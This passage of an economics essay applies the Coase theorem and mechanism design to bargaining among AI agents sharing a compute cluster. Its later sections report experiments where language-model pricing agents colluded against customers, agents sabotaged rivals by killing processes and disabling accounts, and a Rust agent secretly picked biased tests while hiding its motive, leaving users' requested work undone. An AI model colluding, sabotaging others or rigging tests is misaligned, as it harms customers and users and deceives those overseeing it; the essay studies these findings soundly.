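Dixit and Olson found that very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium. Here each of the seven gains only 0.7, so a cost of 1 for joining the talks would keep them all away, although the deal would gain the ten services 35 in total. Agents could cut that cost to 0.01, which would be low enough for ten services but not for 1,000. If 1,000 services each lost 0.1, at least 651 would have to take part, and each would gain about 0.00015, which is less than the cost of joining.

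Hong and Lim (2016) tested the two-stage game with people. The groups were not fully efficient, but they did better than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially the large ones. Letting people talk before they decided made little difference.

A defender of the Coase theorem could reply that nobody really owns a quiet hour if people who don't pay for it still benefit. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) therefore uses an example in which the owner can exclude others. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the gain equally, each is 8 better off.

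But one family can refuse to take part, let the other buy a cable, and negotiate for access afterwards. If they split the value of access evenly, the buyer gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one and the family that refused gains 10. Each family prefers to refuse if it expects the other to buy, but if both refuse, neither gets a cable.

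The example depends on what refusing means. Ellingsen and Paltseva assume that a family can ignore all offers for as long as it likes, but can't make an offer of its own during that time. They consider the second assumption more debatable. In their later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two parties always reach an efficient outcome, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, some situations have only inefficient outcomes. Software agents could easily commit to ignoring offers, since a filter can discard every message from the other services until the deal is done.

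### Coalitions that keep breaking up

A group may be unable to settle on one agreement even if everyone takes part. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example with two smoky factories and a laundry. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) works through it in full. The factories have the right to emit smoke, and bargaining costs nothing.

| Who makes an agreement | Their total profit |
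|---|---|
| nobody | small factory $3,000, large factory $8,000, laundry $24,000 |
| the two factories | $15,000 |
| small factory and laundry | $31,000 |
| large factory and laundry | $36,000 |
| all three | $40,000 |

The best outcome is for the laundry to pay both factories to close, which yields $40,000. Any agreement between two firms leaves the three with $39,000 in total. But however the three firms divide the $40,000, some pair can do better by making its own deal. To keep every pair from leaving, the two factories must get at least $15,000 between them, the small factory and the laundry $31,000, and the large factory and the laundry $36,000. These sums add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms would need $41,000. If a pair does make its own deal, the firm left out can offer one of the two a better one. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group would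 want to leave the "core", and in this game the core is empty.

The instability disappears if the law makes the factories liable for the smoke. They could then offer at most $15,000 for permission to operate, less than the $16,000 their smoke costs the laundry, so they close. With three parties, then, who holds the initial right can determine whether an agreement lasts, even without hidden information or bargaining costs.

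In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. He followed the deals through six rounds, and the firms' average profits settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would earn more under a stable agreement that gave them $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500, so they would want to make it binding. His contract fines a factory $10,000 per period for reopening and the laundry $20,000 for making a separate deal with one factory.

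This reply works if the firms can bind themselves before one pair leaves the talks. Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 that transaction costs can make the instability worse if they rise steeply with the number of parties, because the three-way deal then costs the most. Guzzini and Palestrini show that a flat fee per deal has the opposite effect. They add that firms may hesitate to break a deal if doing so makes future partners wary. A strong enough deterrent of this kind keeps a three-way agreement together, but doesn't guarantee that the firms reach one. Ellingsen and Paltseva object instead that an empty core means the theory makes no prediction, not that it predicts failure.

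Easy negotiation could increase the instability among agents, because they could replace one deal with another many times in a few hours. Holding penalties for breaking a deal in escrow would help more than speeding up messages.

### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes a way to deal with holdouts when a developer wants to build something the neighbours dislike. The homeowners' agents form a bargaining club. Each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that residents do best by answering honestly, because overstating their minimum could make the deal fail and would not earn them more if the deal succeeds, since everyone is paid a "common clearing price".

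That isn't true of the resident with the highest minimum. If everyone must consent and everyone gets the same price, the price has to be at least the highest figure entered. The resident who enters that figure can raise the payment by raising it, and a resident with a slightly lower minimum has the same temptation. The club could remove the temptation by fixing the price in advance. Residents would then do best to report their minimums honestly, but one resident with a minimum above the price could stop the project.

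Suppose each resident's hidden cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and everyone knows that the developer gains 80 per resident. The average cost is 50, so in a large group the building is almost certainly worth more than it costs. The last column of this table gives the highest chance of approval that any rules could achieve if residents must consent and all the money must come from the developer.

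| Residents | Chance that the building is worth its cost | Chance that all accept a fixed price of 80 | Highest chance under any voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 11% | about 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | practically zero | below 0.1% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that if everyone must agree and each person's value is private and independent of the others', the probability that the group agrees to an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

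To see why, suppose a resident's real cost is 20 but she could claim 100. If the developer faces only her, the claim prevents the deal, so she has good reason to be honest. Among 1,000 residents, the same claim raises the average stated cost by only 0.08 and is unlikely to affect the decision. Someone whose cost really is 100 will not consent for less than 100, and the resident with a cost of 20 can get the same payment by making the same claim. For residents to do as well by being honest as by lying, the club would have to give almost everyone close to 100, but the developer will pay only 80.

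The club could make lying risky again by approving the building only when the average stated cost is unusually low. With 100 residents, the limit would have to be about 41. The true average is usually within a few points of 50, so the club would reject nearly every project worth doing.

Krier also expects the agents of 10,000 residents to form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a collective price for a factory's pollution. The coalition would still have to decide how much each member gets, and each member would have the same reason to exaggerate. Forming the coalition faster wouldn't change that, because it doesn't give any one member's report more influence on the outcome.

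Neighbours often know a lot about each other, so the assumption that residents' values are independent may seem too strong. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) allows for such local knowledge and reaches a similar result for rules that treat everyone alike. In a large group, people exaggerate their losses and understate their gains, so the group must either leave things almost as they are or override somebody's rights.

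Earlier theorists found that if people's private information is even slightly correlated, carefully designed bets can induce them to reveal it. Lehrer and Neeman consider such schemes too complex for large groups. Software could handle much of that complexity, but the designer would still need to know what each resident believes about each neighbour.

Lehrer and Neeman point to American oil fields, where several landowners often drill into the same deposit. Owners generally agreed that running each field as a single unit was more efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified.

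Besides the club, Krier proposes taxing residents on the price they claim, making a group that vetoes a project compensate those who would have gained from it, and letting other residents bargain with the holdouts. The first two measures could make projects succeed more often, but they charge people for refusing, which makes consent less voluntary. Dixit and Olson likewise needed a form of coercion to restore efficiency.

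Bargaining is easier in the cluster than in the neighbourhood because B may not need every owner to agree. Suppose 100 jobs have the same range of hidden costs as the residents, B can afford to offer 80 to each, and the service recovers if any 75 of them move. Enough owners will then accept on about nine nights in ten. An owner that refuses runs its job as before, whereas a resident who refuses would still have to live next to the building. Operators can therefore avoid many holdouts by letting agents buy a reduction in total load instead of the consent of particular owners.

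### Rivals who would all gain from restraint

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, apply the problem of numbers to companies that replace workers with AI. In their model, a company that automates a task saves money, but the worker it lays off spends less on the whole industry's products. The company gets all of the saving and bears only part of the lost sales, so it automates more than would be best for the companies as a group. The result depends on five quantities:

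- N is the number of companies, all alike.
- M is the number that join a coalition and maximise their combined profit.
- s is the labour cost saved on each automated task.
- ℓ is the spending that the industry loses for each automated task. It equals the wage, multiplied by the share of lost wages that nothing replaces and by the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate.

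A company acting alone counts only its own share of the lost sales, ℓ/N, and automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. The best fraction for the group is (s − ℓ)/k. A coalition of M companies counts the losses of all its members and chooses (s − Mℓ/N)/k. It therefore still exceeds the best fraction by

ℓ(1 − M/N)/k,

which reaches zero only when every company joins.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35 of a wage, and k = 1, as illustrative figures. With these figures and ten companies, each company acting alone automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for the group. Each member of a five-company coalition automates 52.5%, and each member of a nine-company coalition automates 38.5%. Companies outside the coalition still automate 66.5%, so the formula covers only the members' excess.

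Bargaining between a company and its workers cannot close the gap unless the settlement fully replaces the lost spending, even if an AI agent negotiates for every worker. Severance pay makes automation more expensive and gives laid-off workers money to spend. But much of the harm falls on the owners of rival companies, who are not part of the negotiation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, because each company would still automate too much if negotiation were free. Their own reasons don't fully support this. They say that rivals can't observe how much a company has automated, that members would break a voluntary agreement, and that each company's effect is too small to justify a separate negotiation. But Coase counted checking, enforcing and negotiating as transaction costs. In the earlier example of the two batch jobs, each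 company also gained by running its job whatever the other did, until an enforceable payment of 80 changed that. A court that could observe automation could enforce a similar payment here, so the model shows only that talk alone will fail.

Even if enforcement were free, the problem that Dixit and Olson describe would remain. With the same figures, if all ten companies hold back, each gains 6.1% of its original wage bill compared with no automation. If one leaves and the other nine keep their coalition, the one that left gains 10% and the others 5.1%. With no coalition at all, each gains 1.2%. Every company therefore wants the coalition to exist but would rather stay out of it. This obstacle does come from incentives, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation to overcome it.

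### Deals that harm outsiders

An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still harm others. Suppose B pays A 80 to move its job to the night, when it slows another company's backup and costs that company 70. A and B together gain 40, so the three companies together lose 30. Lower bargaining costs make this deal easier too, and A and B have no reason to invite the third company to the talks.

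Price agreements among sellers are an important case. Suppose several companies sell spare computing hours that cost them 10 each. If they compete, the price is 10 and customers buy 100 hours. If they agree on 30, customers buy 60 hours and the sellers make a profit of 1,200. The customers lose that 1,200, plus about 400 from the hours they no longer buy. In principle, the customers could pay the sellers 1,200 to keep the price at 10 and still lose less than they would at 30. But each customer would get the low price even without contributing, and the sellers would be collecting money just for not forming a cartel.

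Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simple learning programs reached prices above the competitive level this way. It also describes language-model firms that remembered past rounds and divided up markets among themselves without exchanging messages. Shopping agents may not protect buyers, because platforms and sellers can separately learn to exploit the same weakness in an agent.

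*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced the standard test for language models. Two sellers, usually running on GPT-4, set prices for 300 rounds. Each seller saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes but could not write to the other, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Prices settled above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes to the instructions moved them substantially.

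Later experiments give conflicting results on how robust this is. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices by 22%, and agents running on a more recent closed model raised them by 57%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't restore competition, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a similar finding that mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion in markets where two sellers choose quantities. A company therefore can't assume that buying its agent from a different developer than its competitors will prevent collusion.

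High prices don't necessarily mean that agents are enforcing an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) uses an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge. In one set of trials, two sellers running on Qwen3-32B scored 0.96. Telling them to care only about current profit should have lowered prices if only fear of a later price war was keeping them high, but the score was still 0.90. Multiplying every price by ten, which doesn't change the incentives, cut the score to 0.25. These sellers may just have been bad at finding the competitive price. Customers pay too much either way, but a regulator looking for threats or promises between such sellers might find none.

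Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) provides clearer evidence of deliberate agreement. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Banning private messages between sellers' agents would therefore not be enough to prevent price coordination. Hiding rivals' prices might make matching harder, but it would also make it harder for customers to compare offers.

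Anthropic attributes part of this to similarity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which helps them match prices but can ruin other kinds of cooperation. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or cheat, they discussed their plans, settled on the same strategy and then all cheated at the same time. Similar agents also overloaded a shared queue similar to the cluster's. With no other way to coordinate, each checked the queue about 30 times a second to get its own jobs in. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and often different developers.

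In another Anthropic experiment, three agents had incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages, and none knew at first about the others. All the models tested began sabotaging their rivals, for example by killing their processes or disabling their accounts. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some of the more capable models still locked out the other agents before agreeing to a truce.

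In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute by testing which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to appear to be choosing a test for that reason. It won, and the other two agents gave up the rewrites their users had asked for, although those users had never agreed to the contest.

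## Rules and mechanisms designed in advance

The three agents that disagreed about a programming language invented their own contest, so the agent working in Rust could look for tests that favoured Rust. Choosing the test before the dispute began would have prevented this. Designers can also fix the rules for bargaining in advance, and choose rules under which an agent does best by being honest. Such rules always have a drawback. Some need a subsidy, for example, and others work only if agents can't refuse to take part.

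### Rules of encounter

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin developed this approach for software agents in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined rival computer makers whose products had to negotiate with each other. No maker can program its rivals' agents, but the makers can agree on a protocol. If an honest, simple strategy is the best one under that protocol, each maker has a reason to program its agents to use it.

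*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) starts with agents that know each other's values. Both make an offer in every round, and the talks fail if neither concedes. To decide who should concede, each agent calculates how much less it would gain from the other's offer than from its own, and divides that by its gain from its own offer. Suppose A asks 90 for waiting and B offers 65. A would gain 30 at its own price and 5 at B's, so its ratio is 25/30, or 0.83. B would gain 35 at its own price and 10 at A's, so its ratio is 25/35, or 0.71. The agent with the lower ratio has more to lose if the talks fail, so B raises its offer to just over 70, and then A has to concede. If both follow this rule, they end at 80, the price under Nash's solution.

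Agents with private information must first declare their positions, and lying can then benefit them. In one example, two couriers start at a post office, deliver letters along a ring of streets eight blocks long, and return. The first courier has letters for two houses, one block away in one direction and three blocks away in the other. The second has a letter for the house directly opposite the post office, four blocks away. Working separately, each would walk eight blocks. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, and each saves four blocks on average.

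Now suppose the first courier hides the letter for the nearby house. He appears to need to walk only six blocks, so he can refuse any deal that sends him round the whole ring. The second courier has to walk the ring anyway and agrees to take the first courier's declared letter. The first courier walks two blocks to deliver the hidden letter and saves six blocks instead of four.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein remove this advantage by letting the couriers toss a weighted coin for the whole job. The liar, who claims to have less work, would deliver everything with probability 3/8. He would walk eight blocks if he lost the toss and still walk two if he won, an average of 4¼, so he would save only 3¾ blocks, less than if he were honest. The coin also makes it risky to invent a letter, because the other courier may lose the toss and ask for the letter.

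A courier could get round this by writing a fake letter on the spot. On some street maps, the fake letter still benefits him, even with the weighted coin, because it makes his own route look like the only sensible one for him. Rosenschein and Zlotkin showed that no lie about tasks benefits an agent under the weighted coin if an extra task never adds more to the cost of a long list than to the cost of a shorter list contained in it. Two agents that must each fetch a list of datasets, at a fixed fee per dataset, meet this condition. However, one agent then fetches everything, although the two could finish sooner by dividing the list.

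### Paying for honesty

When agents can pay each other, designers can use a more general method. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the only rival bids 8, a bid of 10 wins and the bidder pays 8. Bidding less would not lower that price and might lose the item. Bidding more than 10 would change the result only if the rival also bid more than 10, and the bidder could then win only by paying more than the item is worth to them.

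Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended this idea to other collective decisions. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe the result, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. All agents report their values, and the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total. Each agent then pays

(the most the others could have had without it) − (what the others get in the chosen outcome).

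If the result is negative, the agent receives money.

Suppose A holds the right to the peak hour and both agents report honestly. A waits because B values the hour at 100 and A values it at 60. Without B, A would have had 60, so B pays 60. Without A's consent, B would have lost 100, so A receives 100. If A claimed a minimum of 95, it would still receive 100, but if it claimed 105, it would lose the deal. B would pay 60 whether it reported 100 or 70. Neither agent needs to know anything about the other, so neither has reason to spend computing power guessing the other's limit.

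But B pays 60 and A receives 100, so someone must fund the missing 40. The gap equals the surplus because the mechanism gives each agent the whole surplus as a reward for honesty. Vickrey had already noticed that a public agency running such a market would pay sellers more than it collected from buyers. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the gap averages 16.7 per pair of agents, the smallest subsidy possible under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

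The cluster's operator could try to recover the money by charging each agent 8.3 a night. But an agent in B's position that valued the quiet hour at 20 would expect to gain only 2 from the mechanism, so it would stay out rather than pay the fee.

### Balancing the budget

*Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) showed that designers can avoid the subsidy by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. Each agent receives a payment equal to the average benefit its report brings the other, given the values the other might have. Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Incentive-based Decentralization* calls these "expected-externality payments". The other agent can fund the payment without changing its own incentives, because its own report doesn't affect the amount.

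Suppose again that both values are evenly spread from 0 to 100. If A reports a minimum of s, it will wait whenever B's value is higher, which benefits B by 50 − s²/200 on average, or 32 when the minimum is 60. If B reports a value of b, A will wait whenever its own minimum is lower, which costs A b²/200 on average, or 50 when the value is 100. B pays A the sum of the two, 82, and nobody else has to contribute. A gains 82 − 60 = 22, and B gains 100 − 82 = 18.

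A can't gain by exaggerating. If it claimed a minimum of 70, its own payment would fall from 32 to 25.5, a loss of 6.5. Keeping the hour in the 10% of cases where B's value lies between 60 and 70 would gain it only 6 on average.

The difficulty is that B must pay even when it gets nothing. If B's value were 40, A would run the job and B would still owe 32 + 8 = 40. Knowing only its own value of 40, B would expect to lose about 25 by taking part. A could refund B a fixed amount every night, but if the refund were more than 16.7, A would sometimes prefer to stay out. With a refund of 16.7, B would still expect to lose up to 16.7, the same amount as the earlier shortfall.

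The two companies might join willingly if they signed a year-long contract before knowing each night's values. With a fixed nightly refund of 25 from A to B, each would expect to gain 8.3 a night. On the night in our example, B would pay 57 after the refund, and A would have to give up an hour worth 60. A would want to withdraw that evening, so the contract must not allow withdrawal.

The operator must also know how the values are distributed. Suppose it assumes an even spread when B's value is nearly always above 80. If A reports any minimum below 80, it will have to wait almost every night, so it does better to report 0 and collect 50 than to report 60 and collect 32.

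### Sharing the right

Getting honest reports is so expensive in these examples partly because A owns the whole right, so A is sure to be the seller and B the buyer. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers an asset that several parties own jointly. An owner with half the asset may end up buying the other half or selling its own, so it can't be sure whether to overstate or understate what the asset is worth to it.

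Suppose two owners share an asset, each knows only its own value for it, and both values are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. Efficient trade is possible without a subsidy or compulsion if the squares of their shares add up to no more than 2/3, which means each share must be between about 21% and 79%.

Suppose A and B each own half of the right to decide whether the job runs, and A values the hour at 60 and B at 100. If they don't trade, the scheduler tosses a coin for control. Cramton and colleagues propose a bidding game in which the higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, an agent with value v bids v²/200, so A bids 18, B bids 50, and B pays A 32 for control. A gives up a half worth 30, so it gains 2. B gives up a half worth 50 and pays 32 for an hour worth 100, so it gains 18. An agent that values the hour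 at 50 has the lowest expected gain, which is still about 4.

If the shares are unequal, the owner with the larger share receives a fixed payment before the bidding. With shares of 70% and 30%, this payment is 10. In a simpler auction, the winner pays the other owner half of an agreed price based on the two bids. This auction needs no fixed payment, but it works only if neither share exceeds 57.7%.

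Cramton and colleagues apply their result to a proposal by American regulators to distribute landing slots at busy airports by lottery. A lottery makes one airline the sole owner of a slot, so hidden values again make it hard to resell. Cramton and colleagues would instead give each airline a share of the slot equal to its chance of winning the lottery, and let the airlines bid. Similarly, the cluster's operator should give A and B shares in every peak hour rather than assign them alternate nights, which would make one of them the sole owner of each night's peak hour.

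More owners make this easier. With evenly spread values, the largest share one owner can hold rises from 79% with two owners to 82% with 20 and 88% with 200. Greater numbers made it harder for Krier's residents, but they all had to live with the same building, whereas only one owner gets the slot.

The range of 21% to 79% would change if B's values were usually higher than A's. Shared ownership also helps less when one agent knows something that affects the value to both. In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu finds that unequal information is then a major obstacle, whereas with private values the main obstacle is unequal ownership. For example, if only B knew whether the cluster would be reliable at noon, A would hesitate to buy the hour if B seemed eager to sell.

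### Taxing the price an owner names

A self-assessed tax also weakens sole ownership. The owner names a price, pays a percentage of it as tax, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Owners can lower their tax by naming a lower price, but then they risk having to sell for too little. Economists often call this a Harberger tax, after Arnold Harberger, who suggested in the 1960s that property owners declare their own valuations for tax. Krier's proposal to tax residents on the price they claim uses the same idea.

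Suppose A owns the peak hour and knows only that the hour's value to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A owes the tax whether or not B buys. The table shows the price that earns A the most on average.

| What the hour is worth to A | Price with no tax | Price with a 40% tax | Price with a 60% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 90 | 95 | 75 | 65 |

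With no tax, A asks 80 for an hour worth 60 to it and misses the deal if B's value is 70. With a 40% tax on its asking price, A does best to ask exactly 60. B would buy at that price 40% of the time, so asking 1 more would bring in 0.4 more on average, all of which would go to the extra tax. Owners with other values face different chances of a sale, so no single rate can make them all ask their true value. At 40%, an owner who values the hour at 20 still asks more than that, and one who values it at 90 asks so little that a buyer who values it at only 80 can buy it.

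The tax also discourages investments that are worth more than they cost. Suppose A's company could spend 24 on improvements that would make the hour worth 30 more to it. If A raises its price by 30 to protect the improvement, it pays 12 more in tax and keeps only 18 of the gain, less than the 24 spent. If A leaves the price alone, B may buy the improved hour at the old price.

Possession is also less secure under this tax. Suppose A has a five-hour job worth 300 if it runs without a break and nothing otherwise. A buyer could take the third hour for 60 and ruin the whole job. To rule that out, A would have to price every hour at 300 and pay tax on 1,500. The operator could let A name one price for the whole job, or require buyers to give notice. Without such protections, the tax suits short, interchangeable slots better than resources an agent has planned around.

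### Testing rules on language models

CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues compared safeguards for cooperation, also tests whether language models respond to rules as theory predicts. Six agents, all instructed to maximise their own points, played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game of contributing to a common fund, a trust game between an investor and a partner, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

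In repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the agents saw what had happened in the previous three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted and then played under the winning one. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

In the table, 0% means everybody acts selfishly and 100% means everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

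| Rule | Share of the possible gain, all six agents equally common | Share after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

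Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can each sustain complete cooperation between rational players. But universal selfishness is also an equilibrium under each of them, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur. The large differences in the first column therefore give designers information they can't get from the proofs.

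Without any added rule, successful models drove out the more cooperative ones as they spread, which made outcomes worse. Under repeated play, mediators or contracts, the same process favoured models that could cooperate under the rule. The figures near 100% therefore describe a market in which users have already abandoned weak agents, and they do not reliably predict results in a cluster where some companies still run old agents.

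Contracts raised the total payoff the most but divided it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

### Misreading, collusion and false names

Some agents failed to use rules that would have helped them. With a mediator, GPT-4o got only 24% of the possible gain, and both GPT-4o and the Qwen model often didn't delegate to the mediator the agents had chosen. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best and still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Under the reputation mechanism, the agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. An operator can also reduce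 these mistakes by asking agents only for their values and letting its own software play the honest strategy.

Two agents that understand the rules can exploit them together. If the operator subsidises the VCG mechanism, A can report a minimum of 0 and B a value of 1,000. B then pays 0, A receives 1,000, and their companies share the 1,000, which came entirely from the operator. One company could do the same alone by registering both agents and inventing the conflict. The expected-externality mechanism is safe from this particular fraud because all the money comes from the agents.

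*Bidder collusion* (2006) notes that people who propose new auctions seem to give collusion little attention, though it is probably the most serious practical threat to the seller's revenue. In VCG auctions, even bidders who would otherwise lose can gain by colluding. Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of two radio licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for a single licence. Two others each value a single licence at $0.5 billion, so they should lose. But if each of them bids $2 billion for one licence, both win and pay nothing. Each bid alone matches the first bidder's offer for the pair, so neither winner appears to make the other bidders worse off.

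One company that values the pair at $1 billion could use the same strategy by bidding under two names. It would then win the licences even though the other bidder would pay twice as much for them, and the seller would get nothing instead of $1 billion. The strategy fails if the other bidder would also pay $1 billion for either licence alone, because each false name would then have to pay $1 billion. On a cluster, VCG auctions are therefore most vulnerable to false-name bidding when some jobs need several machines at once and can't use fewer.

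False names can also defeat shared ownership. If the operator gives every registered agent an equal share of the peak hour, B's company can register four agents while A's registers one, and so own 80%, just beyond the range in which efficient voluntary trade is possible. To prevent this, the operator would have to assign shares to companies whose identities it had checked. A self-assessed tax is less vulnerable because a second name doesn't get its owner a lower price or a smaller tax bill.

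Sellers can use false names as well. Suppose the operator sells an hour in a Vickrey auction, B bids 100, and the next bid is 60. If the operator adds a fake bid of 99, B pays 99 instead of 60. Bidders who place fake bids for the seller are called shills, and *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites a finding that they made up nearly 10% of all bidders on eBay Motors. An honest bid in a sealed auction reveals B's limit to whoever runs it, so B should bid honestly only if it trusts the operator or can check afterwards that the other bids were real.

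## Who sets the rules: agents, platforms or states

B could refuse to bid until the operator agreed to let it check for fake bids, but somebody has to make that rule too. Suppose A and B try to set the rules themselves. They have no secrets and must choose which of them makes a single final offer. The price will be just over 60 if B makes it and almost 100 if A does. This choice decides who gets nearly all of the surplus of 40, so the agents have the same dispute as before. They could bargain over the procedure, but then they would need a procedure for that bargain.

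The agents can escape this regress if they choose a procedure before they know which side they will be on. Two companies that each expect to have the batch job on half of all nights have no reason to prefer either procedure. If the agents already know their sides, they need an existing custom or an outsider who can impose a rule.

In *The Cost of Coase* (1982), the legal economist Robert Cooter argued that the Coase theorem overlooks how hard it is to divide a surplus. He contrasted it with an opposite view, which he named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, that parties will fail to divide a surplus unless someone with power over them dictates the terms. Cooter accepted neither view as literally true, but they suggest different jobs for a lawmaker. A Coasean lawmaker makes rights clear and bargaining easy, then leaves the parties alone. A Hobbesian lawmaker expects talks to break down and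 tries to limit the damage, perhaps by banning threats or by giving B the right to a quiet hour, so that A waits even if the agents never speak.

A ruler who dictates terms also has interests. Suppose a ruler earns 30 a year from a monopoly that costs the citizens 100. The citizens would pay 50 to end it, but the ruler could take the money and then bring the monopoly back. If the ruler gave up power first, the citizens could stop paying. Daron Acemoglu (2003) argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that societies keep harmful policies for this reason, even when everyone could gain from a change. No outside power can make a state keep its promises the way a court can enforce a contract between two companies. A cluster's operator has less freedom than a ruler, because its customers can sue it or leave.

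### Rules that grew from below

People have often made workable rules without a central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers had fought over the best sites. After roughly a decade of trial and error, they settled on a rota. Each September they drew lots for a list of named sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone had a fair chance at the good sites. The fishers could mostly enforce the rota themselves, because a fisher who was due at a good site would notice anyone already there.

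A rota for the peak hour would ignore how much each company needed it on a given night. But it would work without payments or honest reports of need, and B could check from the log that it was followed.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users could change, monitoring, penalties that started small, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments also had to respect the users' right to organise. Alanya's fishers involved the state to some extent by lodging their list with the mayor and the local police.

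In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how real ranchers in Shasta County, California, handled stray cattle, the problem in Coase's example. Cattle owners were legally liable for more of the damage in some parts of the county than in others, but neighbours behaved much the same way in both. They believed that owners should control their animals, repaid damage with favours more often than cash, and gossiped about people who did neither. The law made little difference, as Coase had predicted, but this was because neighbours largely ignored it rather than bargaining around it.

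Both groups were fairly small, and their members expected to deal with each other for years. Gossip would not restrain agents that can change their names. Agents could try out far more rules in a week than the fishers did in a decade, but their principals would bear the consequences of the failures.

A custom can also benefit a group at everyone else's expense. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a February 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. It proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". This norm was useful to the sellers because it let them act as a cartel against their customers.

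### How much to leave to the agents

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, would leave most conflicts to agents. His best argument draws on his former London neighbourhood, which kept most cars out at certain times, annoying taxi drivers and local merchants. No council could know how much each trip mattered, or how much each resident valued a quiet street. With agents, a taxi could pay a fee that changed with demand, and a woman in labour could pass for free. The rule would adjust within seconds, whereas a council vote could take years.

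Krier still wants a state to define property rights, run the courts, and forbid acts that no payment could make good, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. Communities could decide some questions by a vote that counts everyone equally, regardless of wealth. An agent would have to obey the law first, then its provider's terms, and then its user.

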